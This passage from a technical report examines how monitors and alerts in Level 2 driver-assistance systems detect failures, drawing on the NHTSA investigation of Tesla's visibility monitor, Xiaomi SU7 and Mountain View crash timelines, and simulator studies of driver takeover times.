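*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studied networks that write out their reasoning before they plan a path, and used language models to check whether the plan was consistent with the reasoning. In 100 cases, of which nine were unsafe, one small language model flagged seven of the unsafe cases and 32 of the 91 safe ones. A simple rule that required a two-second gap to the vehicle ahead flagged four unsafe cases and 33 safe ones. With only nine unsafe cases, this is weak evidence that the language model detects more of them than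 the rule does. In a separate set of 15 cases, a rule-based monitor flagged four and SelfOracle flagged one or two.

Speed was a greater obstacle for some of these monitors. The small language model took a median of 30.5 seconds per check, during which a car at 108 km/h would travel more than 900 m. A faster model made nearly ten checks a second, but it ran on a remote server, so a car that relied on it would need a constant data connection.

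A learned monitor would also have to meet the integrity level for its role, which is much harder to show for a second network than for a short program. Designers could make this easier by limiting what the learned monitor can do. Its alarm might only make the car check more strictly whether the driver is watching, so a false alarm would do little harm. A request to take over the steering could then depend on a simple rule whose false alarms and missed malfunctions engineers have measured.

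## Warnings that came too late: Tesla's visibility monitor and the Xiaomi SU7 crash

It is hard for a monitor to check whether a network has interpreted the road correctly, but easier to check whether the camera images are clear enough to use, because fog lowers their contrast and low sun turns part of the picture white. Tesla has a monitor for image quality in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets as well as motorways. FSD does much more than keep a lane, but it finds the lane with the cameras that this monitor checks, so glare or fog can affect its steering.

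NHTSA calls Tesla's visibility monitor a degradation detection system. Since October 2024, the agency has been investigating whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver early enough.

### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla's driver assistance once used radar as well as cameras. Radar tends to keep working when cameras fail in fog or glare. In mid-2021 Tesla began to rely on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and installed it in new and existing cars by software update. Tesla thus stopped using a sensor whose weaknesses differed from the cameras' and added a monitor that apparently has to detect camera problems from the cameras' own images.

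One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us", and its contents are not public. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* recounts that the evaluation started from this crash and three others that involved Model 3 cars.

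On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and extended it from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency takes this step when its findings suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. By then the case included nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents.

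### The nine crashes

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes with the same pattern, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures therefore concern obstacles more than lane position, but the driver faces the same difficulty as in a silent lane-keeping failure.

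NHTSA's wording covers three different defects. A driver could not tell them apart, but an engineer with the car's data could.

| Defect | What the data would contain | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never detects the condition | Poor images and no internal alarm | Another sensor, or a monitor that covers the condition |
| The monitor detects it late | An internal alarm long after the images deteriorated | A lower threshold or a shorter wait, with more false alarms |
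| The monitor detects it but the driver gets no alert | A timely internal alarm and no warning, or a late one | A different rule for when to warn |

Most of the lane indicators that Yang and colleagues tested had the defect in the first row. NHTSA has not published a breakdown for the nine Tesla crashes.

Tesla told NHTSA that, by its own analysis, the updated monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been in the cars. This implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. Even in the three, the effect could have been anything from a slightly earlier alert to no crash at all. An Associated Press report in Newsday said Tesla had told regulators that the three crashes would not have occurred, but NHTSA's documents do not support that. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had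 it.

The documents show that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but its failure rate cannot be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. When the monitor warns in time, there is usually no crash and no report, so successes are missing from the evidence. Some failures are probably missing too. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

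Low sun could impair the driving cameras and, at the same time, the system that checks whether the driver is ready to take over. According to Tesla's owner's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, the camera-based driver monitoring will not activate when the driver wears sunglasses. A driver facing the sun is likely to be wearing them.

### Signs of a learned detector

No public document describes how the monitor works, but NHTSA's questions in the July letter suggest that it is learned. The agency asks about two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct and false detections. A hand-written rule would not need training data. NHTSA wrote these questions after reading Tesla's earlier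 answers, so they are unlikely to be guesses.

NHTSA's letter doesn't settle whether Tesla's visibility monitor uses AI. It asks Tesla to describe the "software logic and/or algorithms" that detect poor visibility, and mentions confidence scores and sensor status monitoring as possible methods. The most likely design is a network that scores the image, followed by a fixed rule that compares the score with a threshold. Such a monitor would rely on AI, and its blind spots would depend on its training images. If few of those images contained blowing dust, for instance, the monitor might miss dust on the road.

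A program with an explicit rule could measure the contrast of each image and the share of pixels that are completely white. It would detect thick fog and direct sun without any training, but it might also raise false alarms at the end of a tunnel or behind a white truck. The agency also asks about this trade-off. It requests every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections.

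Tesla has also tried to remove the cause of some alarms. In the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA cites an April 2025 company statement that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. If that is correct, it solves only one of the three problems under investigation, because better processing can recover little of what thick fog or dust hides. The change could also interfere with the monitor, since a classifier trained on the old images may not suit the new ones. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds when it made the change.

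### Four intervals between fog and handover

The most useful part of the letter for judging a monitor is the request that Tesla report four time intervals for each condition in which FSD detects poor visibility and hands control to the driver, and for each degree of severity.

| Interval | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| From the obscurity coming into view to its recognition | The detection delay, including any wait for confirmation |
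| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | How long FSD drives on images it has already classed as poor before it settles on a response |
| From initial detection to the driver's alert | Whether the design holds back a warning that it could give |
| From the alert to disengagement | How long the driver has to take over while the car still steers |

The second and third of these intervals both begin when the system recognises the problem, so adding up the intervals would count some time twice. The driver learns of the problem after the first and third have passed.

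Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, and low sun begins to impair their cameras eight seconds before they would reach a stopped vehicle. The first car's monitor takes five seconds to detect the glare and then alerts the driver at once. The second car's monitor detects it immediately, but the software waits five seconds before alerting the driver. Both drivers have three seconds left, or 90 m. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 m, so each has 1.1 seconds to respond. The first car needs a better detector, while the second needs only a change to its alert rule. An investigator could not tell which fix a car needs without separate figures for the time taken to detect the glare and the time from detection to alert.

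No single interval between the alert and disengagement is best. With no interval, the steering stops just as the driver learns of the problem, which is most dangerous in a bend. A longer interval gives the driver time to respond, but the car keeps steering with impaired cameras in the meantime. Becker and colleagues preferred continued steering when the driver is not engaged. NHTSA also asks what braking, deceleration or steering FSD carries out at or before disengagement, since these actions could make a longer interval safer.

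The detection delay will be difficult to measure for fog. Glare can begin suddenly when a car comes over a hill, but fog often thickens gradually, and two engineers could reasonably disagree by several seconds about when it started. A short delay in Tesla's answer would mean little without a definition of when the condition began. If the monitor never recognises a condition, there is no delay to measure, so the agency also wants a list of the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

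For each crash, NHTSA also requests the time from the last visibility alert to the impact, which none of the four intervals measures. This figure could mislead on its own, because it would be the same for a car that gave warnings 20 seconds and one second before impact as for a car that gave only the later one. The agency therefore also requests the number of alerts, divided into visual ones, visual ones with sound, and "non-driver facing" ones. An alert in the last category would be an alarm within the software that the driver never received. If Tesla's data contain such alarms from well before a crash, the monitor detected the poor visibility early, but the car did not pass those alarms on to the driver.

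### A yellow warning without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Electrek (2026) describes this as softening a warning. Becker and colleagues' warning scheme could justify the new color if FSD continues with restrictions. Removing the chime is harder to justify, because a silent icon doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone, and a driver who is watching the road may not see it either. Tesla's reasons are not public, but it may have wanted to spare drivers a frequent and annoying alarm. NHTSA has asked for any studies on how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

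Drivers' beliefs about the system also affect how attentive they are in bad weather. NHTSA quotes a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who trusts these statements has less reason to pay closer attention as fog thickens, and so depends more on the alert.

### Tesla's answers and the state of the case

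Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond. The public may learn little from them. In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first response confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). When Land Line checked the investigation's web page after the March upgrade, nearly all of its 55 documents were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

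In an article written after a Tesla hit a police car in California on 13 October 2026, Digital Trends still describes the March upgrade as the latest step in the case, so there was apparently no recall or final finding by then. The values for the four intervals are not public.

### Xiaomi's timeline

Some of the numbers missing from the Tesla case are available for a crash in China. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 Standard Edition hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing the three university students inside. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 system that controls speed, steering and lane changes on motorways. Road construction had closed the normal carriageway, and barriers directed traffic into a lane on the opposite side.

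Three days later, Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives in full. These are the entries up to the crash:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Request to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert for an obstacle ahead; NOA begins to slow the car |
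| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over; steering wheel 22.06 degrees to the left, brake pedal at 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | Steering wheel 1.06 degrees to the right, brake pedal at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact with the barrier at about 97 km/h |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call triggered |

The entries are in whole seconds, so the intervals between them are imprecise. The driver took over about one second after the alert, but the true figure could be anything from almost zero to almost two. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the time from alert to impact at no more than three seconds, and the Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) report *小米SU7事故后* (2025) puts it at about two. The entries allow for a maximum of almost five.

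Another Chinese newspaper report, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), places the car about 64 m from the obstacle at the time of the alert. A car at 116 km/h covers 64 m in two seconds, so this distance may be a calculation from the timeline rather than a measurement. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* estimates 60 to 130 m, or about two to four seconds at that speed.

All these figures come from preliminary data from Xiaomi, which had not yet had access to the wreck. The car's owner, whose fiancée was one of the victims, was skeptical of the company's account. An official report could confirm or correct it, but may never be made public. Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which covers a different SU7 crash, notes that such reports usually aren't accessible to the public in China.

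### What triggered the alert

The message in the car warned of an obstacle ahead. Xiaomi has not identified the object, but KrASIA names a concrete divider, cones and water-filled barriers as possibilities. The alert came from the perception system, only when it detected something in the car's path. Nothing in the timeline suggests that a separate monitor had found the perception system unreliable. The timeline also includes no alert about the roadworks or the diversion, although either would have been a reason to return control before the obstacle came into range.

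Late detection fits the Xiaomi crash best of the defects described for Tesla. NOA issued the alert and began to slow the car within the same second, so there is no sign that it delayed the warning. But Xiaomi's summary would not show whether the software had detected the object earlier with too little confidence to act.

The sensors may explain much of the delay. The Standard Edition has 11 cameras, one radar and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An industry insider quoted by KrASIA said that systems of this type can detect objects up to about 100 m away on a motorway, but become much less reliable beyond 60 m. At 116 km/h, a car covers 60 m in 1.9 seconds. This is close to the shortest estimate of the warning time, so the alert may have come about as early as the system could reliably give it. The radar evidently did not help enough.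 Such systems are known to be weak at detecting stationary obstacles at long range.

Automatic emergency braking could have acted as a second layer of protection. The SU7's version works between 8 and 135 km/h but responds only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. It ignores cones, water barriers and similar objects, according to Xiaomi's statement in *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire in Fatal SU7 Car* (Zhang, 2025). TechNode links this restriction to the risk of false braking. A designer who wants fewer false alarms in both systems can easily leave both unable to respond to the same objects, such as a barrier at a construction site.

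### How much earlier the alert had to come

The Southern Metropolis Daily cites Xiaomi's claim that the car can stop from 100 km/h in 35.5 m. That implies a deceleration of v²/(2d) = 10.9 m/s², which takes a dry road, good tires and full pressure on the pedal. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, the same braking from 116 km/h takes 35.5 · 1.16² = 47.8 m. The car also travels 32.2 m for every second before the driver brakes. The total distance needed to stop is therefore

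d = 32.2 · t + 47.8

where t is the driver's response time in seconds and d is in metres. The next table compares this distance with an alert at 64 m. It uses the driver's response of about one second, an average of 2.3 seconds that TechNode attributes to NHTSA, and the 10 seconds suggested in Chinese government guidelines. The last column assumes firmer than normal but not full braking, at 6 m/s².

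| Response time | Full braking | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 80 m; alert 0.5 s earlier | 119 m; alert 1.7 s earlier |
| 2.3 s | 122 m; alert 1.8 s earlier | 161 m; alert 3.0 s earlier |
| 10 s | 370 m; alert 9.5 s earlier | 409 m; alert 10.7 s earlier |

An average driver would thus have needed the alert about two to three seconds earlier, at a distance of 120 to 160 m. Such a system detects objects reliably only within 60 m, at most half that distance, so changing the alert's threshold could not close the gap. With a 60 m range, a driver who needs 2.3 seconds to react can stop in time only from about 68 km/h or less, even with full braking. A system with this range would have to slow the car at roadworks or return control before reaching them.

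Changing lanes was another possible way to avoid the crash. Zhang Kangkang, a vehicle researcher at Tsinghua University, told the Southern Metropolis Daily that a driver who was not speeding and took over promptly should be able to change lanes at high speed, but that two seconds may not be enough, depending on the car and the driver. He also pointed out that takeover time is a Level 3 concept and does not shift responsibility away from a Level 2 driver, which is a sound legal point but does not change how long the driver had to brake.

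Zhu Xichan, a professor of vehicle safety at Tongji University, considered the alert too late and the driver's braking too weak. The pedal data support his view of the braking, since hard braking typically takes a pedal position of about 60 percent, according to KrASIA. If the car was 64 m from the barrier at the alert and the driver had braked fully one second later, the car would still have hit the barrier, but at about 67 km/h instead of 97 and with less than half the energy.

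The timeline also allows for an alert four seconds before impact. The car would then have been nearly 120 m away, and full braking after one second would have stopped it well before the point of impact. The driver's takeover also switched NOA off. Xiaomi did not publish how hard NOA was braking, so it is unclear whether the driver's input made the car slow down more or less than before.

Zhu also argued that a car should withdraw NOA from a driver who remains distracted after two or more warnings. The last recorded warning about the driver came more than seven minutes before the obstacle alert. If the car had returned control then, gradually and on a clear stretch of road, she would have had minutes to settle into driving. It is uncertain whether the rule would have applied, because the published data do not include how long she was distracted or whether her hands were back on the wheel.

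In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 Standard Edition cars for a software update. Some of them might not adequately recognise a hazard, warn the driver or respond in rare extreme situations, according to Jiemian's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*. The recall came about six months after the fatal crash, but it is not an official finding on its cause. An over-the-air update can make the car warn earlier or slow down sooner at roadworks, but it cannot add a lidar sensor.

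## How quickly drivers respond when lane keeping fails: a fatal crash and simulator experiments

The Xiaomi driver got an alert, but only seconds before the impact. In a silent failure there is no alert, so takeover time starts when the car begins to go wrong and includes the time the driver needs to notice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, documents such a failure second by second in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

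### Six seconds in Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and its steering function, Autosteer, normally keeps the car in the middle of the lane. In Mountain View, California, an exit lane splits off to the left of the lane he was using. The two lanes are separated by a gore, a paved triangle with white lines along its sides where nobody is supposed to drive. It is 192 m long and ends at a concrete barrier shielded by a crash attenuator, which absorbs the energy of an impact.

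| Time before impact | Distance to the attenuator | Speed | Steering wheel | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 s | 199 m | 103 km/h | 1.6° left | The Tesla follows a car about 25 m ahead |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | 103 km/h | 5.6° left | Autosteer turns toward the gore |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | 100 km/h | 0.3° right | The Tesla is in the middle of the gore, no longer detects a car ahead and starts to accelerate |
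| 1.9 s | 58 m | 105 km/h | 1.0° right | The Tesla is still accelerating |
| 0 s | 0 m | 114 km/h | not recorded | Impact |

The line between the driver's lane and the gore was worn, while the line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its estimate of the lane, had picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. The car then settled midway between the gore's two lines, apparently because the software had mistaken the gore for the lane. The NTSB could not establish exactly why this happened. The sun was slightly to the left of the camera's direction of view, but investigators who drove the route a few days later could see the lines well.

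Once the Tesla no longer detected a car ahead, its cruise control accelerated the car toward the 121 km/h that the driver had set. The forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not attenuators. The driver died of his injuries. An earlier crash had crushed the attenuator, and the NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the highway authority had repaired it.

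### What a simple monitor could have detected

An actuator limit would probably not have stopped the turn. The car recorded a lateral acceleration of 0.122 g, or 1.2 m/s², well below the 3 m/s² that openpilot's limits are based on. The true peak may have been higher, since the data table has only one reading per second.

A lane-width check looks more promising. If the gore widened evenly to its full 5.3 m, it was only about 2.2 m wide where the Tesla was centered in it, while the real lanes there are 3.5 to 3.9 m wide. A rule that rejected any lane narrower than 2.5 m could have raised an alarm about four seconds before impact if the software was tracking both lines of the gore, which is likely but unproven. But such a rule also tends to raise false alarms at exits like this one.

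Tesla added a related check in June 2018. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, the car now gives an immediate alert when it detects unusual lane lines or finds neither a valid lane nor a car ahead. The NTSB said it was unknown whether this check would have prevented the crash.

### The warnings and the driver

In 2018, Autosteer monitored the driver's attention mainly through the torque of his hands on the steering wheel, though using the turn signal, the cruise control lever or a button on the wheel also counted. When following another car on a motorway, it showed the first visual alert after three minutes without any of these signs. It added a sound 15 seconds later if the driver still did not respond.

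The driver had received two visual alerts and one audible alert earlier in the trip. He received none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands were off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel for 43 percent of the final minute. It detected none from the turn into the gore until the impact, and he neither braked nor steered during that time. A strategy game was open on his phone, and the phone's data traffic was consistent with online play. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him, though the data do not show whether he was holding the phone.

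An attentive driver would have had time to stop. At 1.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 29.2 m/s and was 58 m from the point of impact. Braking at 8 m/s² from that speed takes 53 m. The driver therefore had about four seconds after the wrong turn to start braking hard, or slightly less because brakes need a moment to build up pressure. The driver could also have steered back into the lane, at least early on.

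He had corrected the same error before. The car's data from two earlier commutes, on 27 February and 19 March, show Autosteer turning left at what appears to be the same gore. The data contained no satellite positions, so the NTSB inferred the location from his daily routine. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. After the second incident he wrote to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Three incidents prove little about drivers in general, but they make it unlikely that this driver lacked the skill to recover or did not know about the problem.

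### Silent steering failures in a simulator

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how drivers respond when they are watching. They put 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, in a simulator without motion. An automated car followed a bend at 29 km/h. During each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, so it drifted without any alert toward one edge of the 3 m wide road. The participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over.

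Each participant completed 192 trials. In half of them, they also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of spoken letters, which took attention without requiring them to look at anything. Without intervention, the car would have left the road 2.2 to 19.5 seconds after the failure, depending on the trial. The next table gives average responses without the listening task, calculated from the line the researchers fitted to their data.

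| Time until the car leaves the road | Average response time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

For every extra second available, drivers took 0.64 seconds longer to respond and had 0.36 seconds more left when they did. An engineer therefore can't apply one reaction time from this experiment to every failure.

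Every time the drivers took over, the car was still on the road, and it left the road afterwards in only nine trials, about 0.25 percent. The listening task reduced their margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their first steering correction about 12 percent weaker than in equally urgent trials without the task.

The time left at takeover varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percent of the mean. For the failure in the second row, a response two standard deviations late would leave roughly 0.8 seconds instead of 2.0. About 61 percent of the variation came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and 35 percent came from differences between people. Keeping slow drivers from using lane centering would therefore remove only part of the problem, because a driver who usually responds quickly will sometimes be slow.

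### From the experiment to a bend on a real road

Mole and colleagues used their results to predict what would happen if lane keeping stopped steering in a bend and the car went straight on. At 97 km/h in a bend of 500 m radius, their simulated car leaves the lane after 1.6 seconds. At 113 km/h in a gentler motorway bend of 2,000 m radius, it takes 2.7 seconds. They counted a takeover as too late to stay in the lane if less than half a second was left.

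For a failure that allows two seconds, the model predicts that 1.3 percent of undistracted drivers and 4.4 percent of those with the listening task will leave the lane. The researchers then added one second to every response time, because drivers who do not expect a takeover are about that much slower. With this delay, the car left the lane in more than 75 percent of the failures in the two bends. This is because, before the delay is added, the average driver in the model has only 0.9 seconds left at takeover in the tighter bend and 1.3 seconds in the other.

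Even these predictions overstate the time before the car leaves its lane. The model treats the car as a point, so half of a real car is already over the line when the point reaches it. In the tighter bend, the side of a car 1.85 m wide reaches the line after 1.1 seconds, rather than the 1.6 seconds the model predicts.

### Why sharper failures get faster responses

Drivers' behaviour lies between responding a fixed time after every failure, which would make all the response times in the table equal, and responding a fixed time before they would reach the edge of the road, which would make the last column constant. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond to accumulated error, so a small deviation over a long time counts as much as a large one over a short time.

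A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that a driver takes over when the car's deviation, added up over time, reaches 0.25 metre-seconds. If the car drifts sideways at a constant speed w, the sum after t seconds is

½ · w · t²

If the car drifts at 0.5 m/s, the driver responds after one second, when the car is 0.5 m off its path. If it drifts at 0.125 m/s, the driver responds after two seconds, but the car is then only 0.25 m off. In the experiment, too, drivers responded later to slower drifts but with a larger margin left.

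A monitor can help an attentive driver more when lane keeping fails gradually than when it fails sharply. An attentive driver notices the sharpest failure after about 1.1 seconds, so a monitor that needs a second to raise its alarm adds almost nothing. In a slow drift, the same monitor could help the driver respond a second or more sooner. Gradual failures also give the monitor time to wait for several suspicious images before raising an alarm, which makes false alarms easier to reduce. For a distracted driver, an alarm would be valuable in either kind of failure if it left enough time to respond.

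### Takeovers with a warning

Most experiments use a takeover request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.14 seconds for Level 2, and 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the conditions of an experiment matter far more than the overall mean.

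Comparisons within the same study show best what speeds up or slows down a driver, because everything else stays the same.

| Change in the experiment | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request with sound instead of a visual one only | 1.41 s faster |
| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A visual task that needs no handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
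| A handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |

The time budget is the time between the request, or the visible problem, and the point when it is too late for the driver to respond. The estimated effect of sound is based on at most five studies, so its exact size is uncertain, but it gives some reason to doubt Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its degraded-visibility alert.

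Within individual studies, where the drivers had the same role, a takeover request made them respond faster. Across studies, takeovers with a request took longer on average (2.75 seconds) than those without one (2.40 seconds), probably because the experiments without a request mostly examined Level 2, where participants were already watching the road.

Zhang and colleagues left out studies that required a hand on the wheel, so their Level 2 figure applies to hands-off driving. Drivers who hold the wheel can feel it move and don't have to reach for it. Hussain, Large and Harvey note in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* that recent legislation has begun to relax the hands-on requirement for Level 2, so this difference is becoming more important.

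### Why the average is the wrong design figure

A designer who allows only the average takeover time gives a large share of drivers too little time. Response times also have a long tail, because they can't fall below zero but some are very long. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times can far exceed the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Average times therefore give little information about the drivers who matter most for safety.

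Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long tail.

| Time available | Drivers who respond in time |
|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 57% |
| 4.0 s | 90% |
| 5.8 s | 99% |
| 7.7 s | 99.9% |

In this example, a manufacturer that claims the controllability rating C1, and so counts on 99 percent of drivers, would have to allow 5.8 seconds, more than twice the average. Drivers would still need time after that to steer or brake. The standard deviation is an assumption, but Zhang and colleagues found that it rises closely with the mean. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to delay the slowest drivers even more.

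The average can also mislead in the other direction. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. People with more time often use it to look around before they act, so the second figure doesn't show that a three-second budget is too short for the average driver. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites the meta-analysis as finding that longer budgets go with slower but better takeovers. A slow takeover may be a careful one, which is another reason to count how many drivers keep the car in its lane instead of only timing them.

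### First touch and stable control

In the meta-analysis, response time ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, but the car may still be heading out of its lane at that point. In the Leeds experiment, the first steering correction peaked an average of 0.64 seconds after the takeover. All nine departures from the road also happened after the driver had taken over, so they would have counted as successes if only the driver's first response had been measured.

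In earlier experiments that Mole and colleagues review, drivers also responded to silent failures within one to two seconds when the need to steer was obvious, but their steering could take considerably longer to settle. *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles* (2019) therefore describes recovery by the car's path. The study put 40 people in a simulator and measured the largest distance from the lane center and the total deviation through an S-curve. These measures can distinguish a driver who grabs the wheel quickly and overcorrects from one who starts later and steers smoothly.

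A useful test of lane keeping would report how far the car went over the line and when it was stable again. The time until the driver first touches the wheel is still informative, because it distinguishes drivers who noticed the failure too late from those who noticed in time but steered badly. A better alert could help drivers who notice too late, while those who steer badly may need the system to keep some steering support during the handover.

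### How far simulator results carry over to roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in average takeover time between simple and elaborate simulators, which suggests that the equipment is not the main problem. Participants' expectations probably matter more. Those in Leeds knew their task was to catch failures and met a new one about every 20 seconds for most of an hour, whereas a commuter may drive for weeks without having to correct the car.

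In the meta-analysis, having done one takeover made people a second faster the next time. In the bends that Mole and colleagues modelled, a one-second difference determined whether most cars stayed in their lane. On real roads, traffic, phones and long stretches where nothing happens could also affect how quickly drivers respond.

Other differences would make responses slower in the simulator than in a real car. The Leeds simulator did not move and had no vehicle sounds, so participants could not feel the car start to turn or hear the tires on a line. The exact times are also hard to apply to a motorway because the simulated road was narrow and the speed was low. Mole and colleagues nevertheless regard their predicted lane departures as a lower limit for the real risk. That is probably right for ordinary drivers, since surprise and distraction can easily delay a response by more time than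 motion and sound save, but none of the experiments discussed here measured both effects on the same road.

The Mountain View driver's record is consistent with this reading. His two successful corrections took less than two seconds each, about the time expected from the simulator results for an attentive person and an obvious error. On the third occasion, he had nearly six seconds but did not correct the error in time.

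### Koopman's argument and the attentive driver

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety specialist Koopman concludes from such limits that whenever a driver must intervene, the system must leave enough time for a human response. He puts that time at a fraction of a second in the best case and tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought. He considers it a design defect if a car swerves faster than an ordinary driver can correct, regardless of any instructions about supervision in the owner's manual.

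Koopman also argues that drivers supervise a car less well when it is more reliable. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at each one, but hardly any driver will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row fails to stop at the thousandth. Drivers learn from the car's behaviour what they can safely ignore, and a warning in a manual does little to change that.

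There is good evidence that attentive drivers correct most errors of Level 2 systems. The participants in Leeds kept the car on the road in more than 99 percent of trials, and the Mountain View driver twice steered back in time. In the Florida road study, a driver took over immediately when the car swung toward a truck. Statistics rarely include such successes, so crash reports alone make driver supervision look less effective than it is.

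The disagreement then depends on how many drivers are attentive when the error occurs, and whether that share falls as the system improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lane keeping makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and drivers correct 99 percent of them. One error in 10,000 hours goes uncorrected. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer, but drivers relax and correct only 90 percent, there is still one uncorrected error in 10,000 hours, so the better software has not improved safety. Nobody has measured the real relationship well enough to say whether the drop in errors outweighs the drop in attention. But a manufacturer that relies on attentive drivers needs evidence of their attention from long use of its own system, which a short simulator test cannot provide.

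Koopman's rule is easier to apply to sharp failures than to gentle ones. An actuator limit can slow a swerve enough for most attentive drivers to correct it, but it can't give a driver who is playing a game enough time, because even a gentle error takes the car out of its lane within seconds. The design has to restore that driver's attention before anything goes wrong, or keep the car safe without the driver's help.

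### How long drivers could have seen the hazard

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) provides evidence on driver attention from real crashes. The agency reviewed 956 reported crashes, 446 of them in detail, for the Autopilot investigation that this document closed. In 143 of the detailed cases, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, the agency could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

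| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

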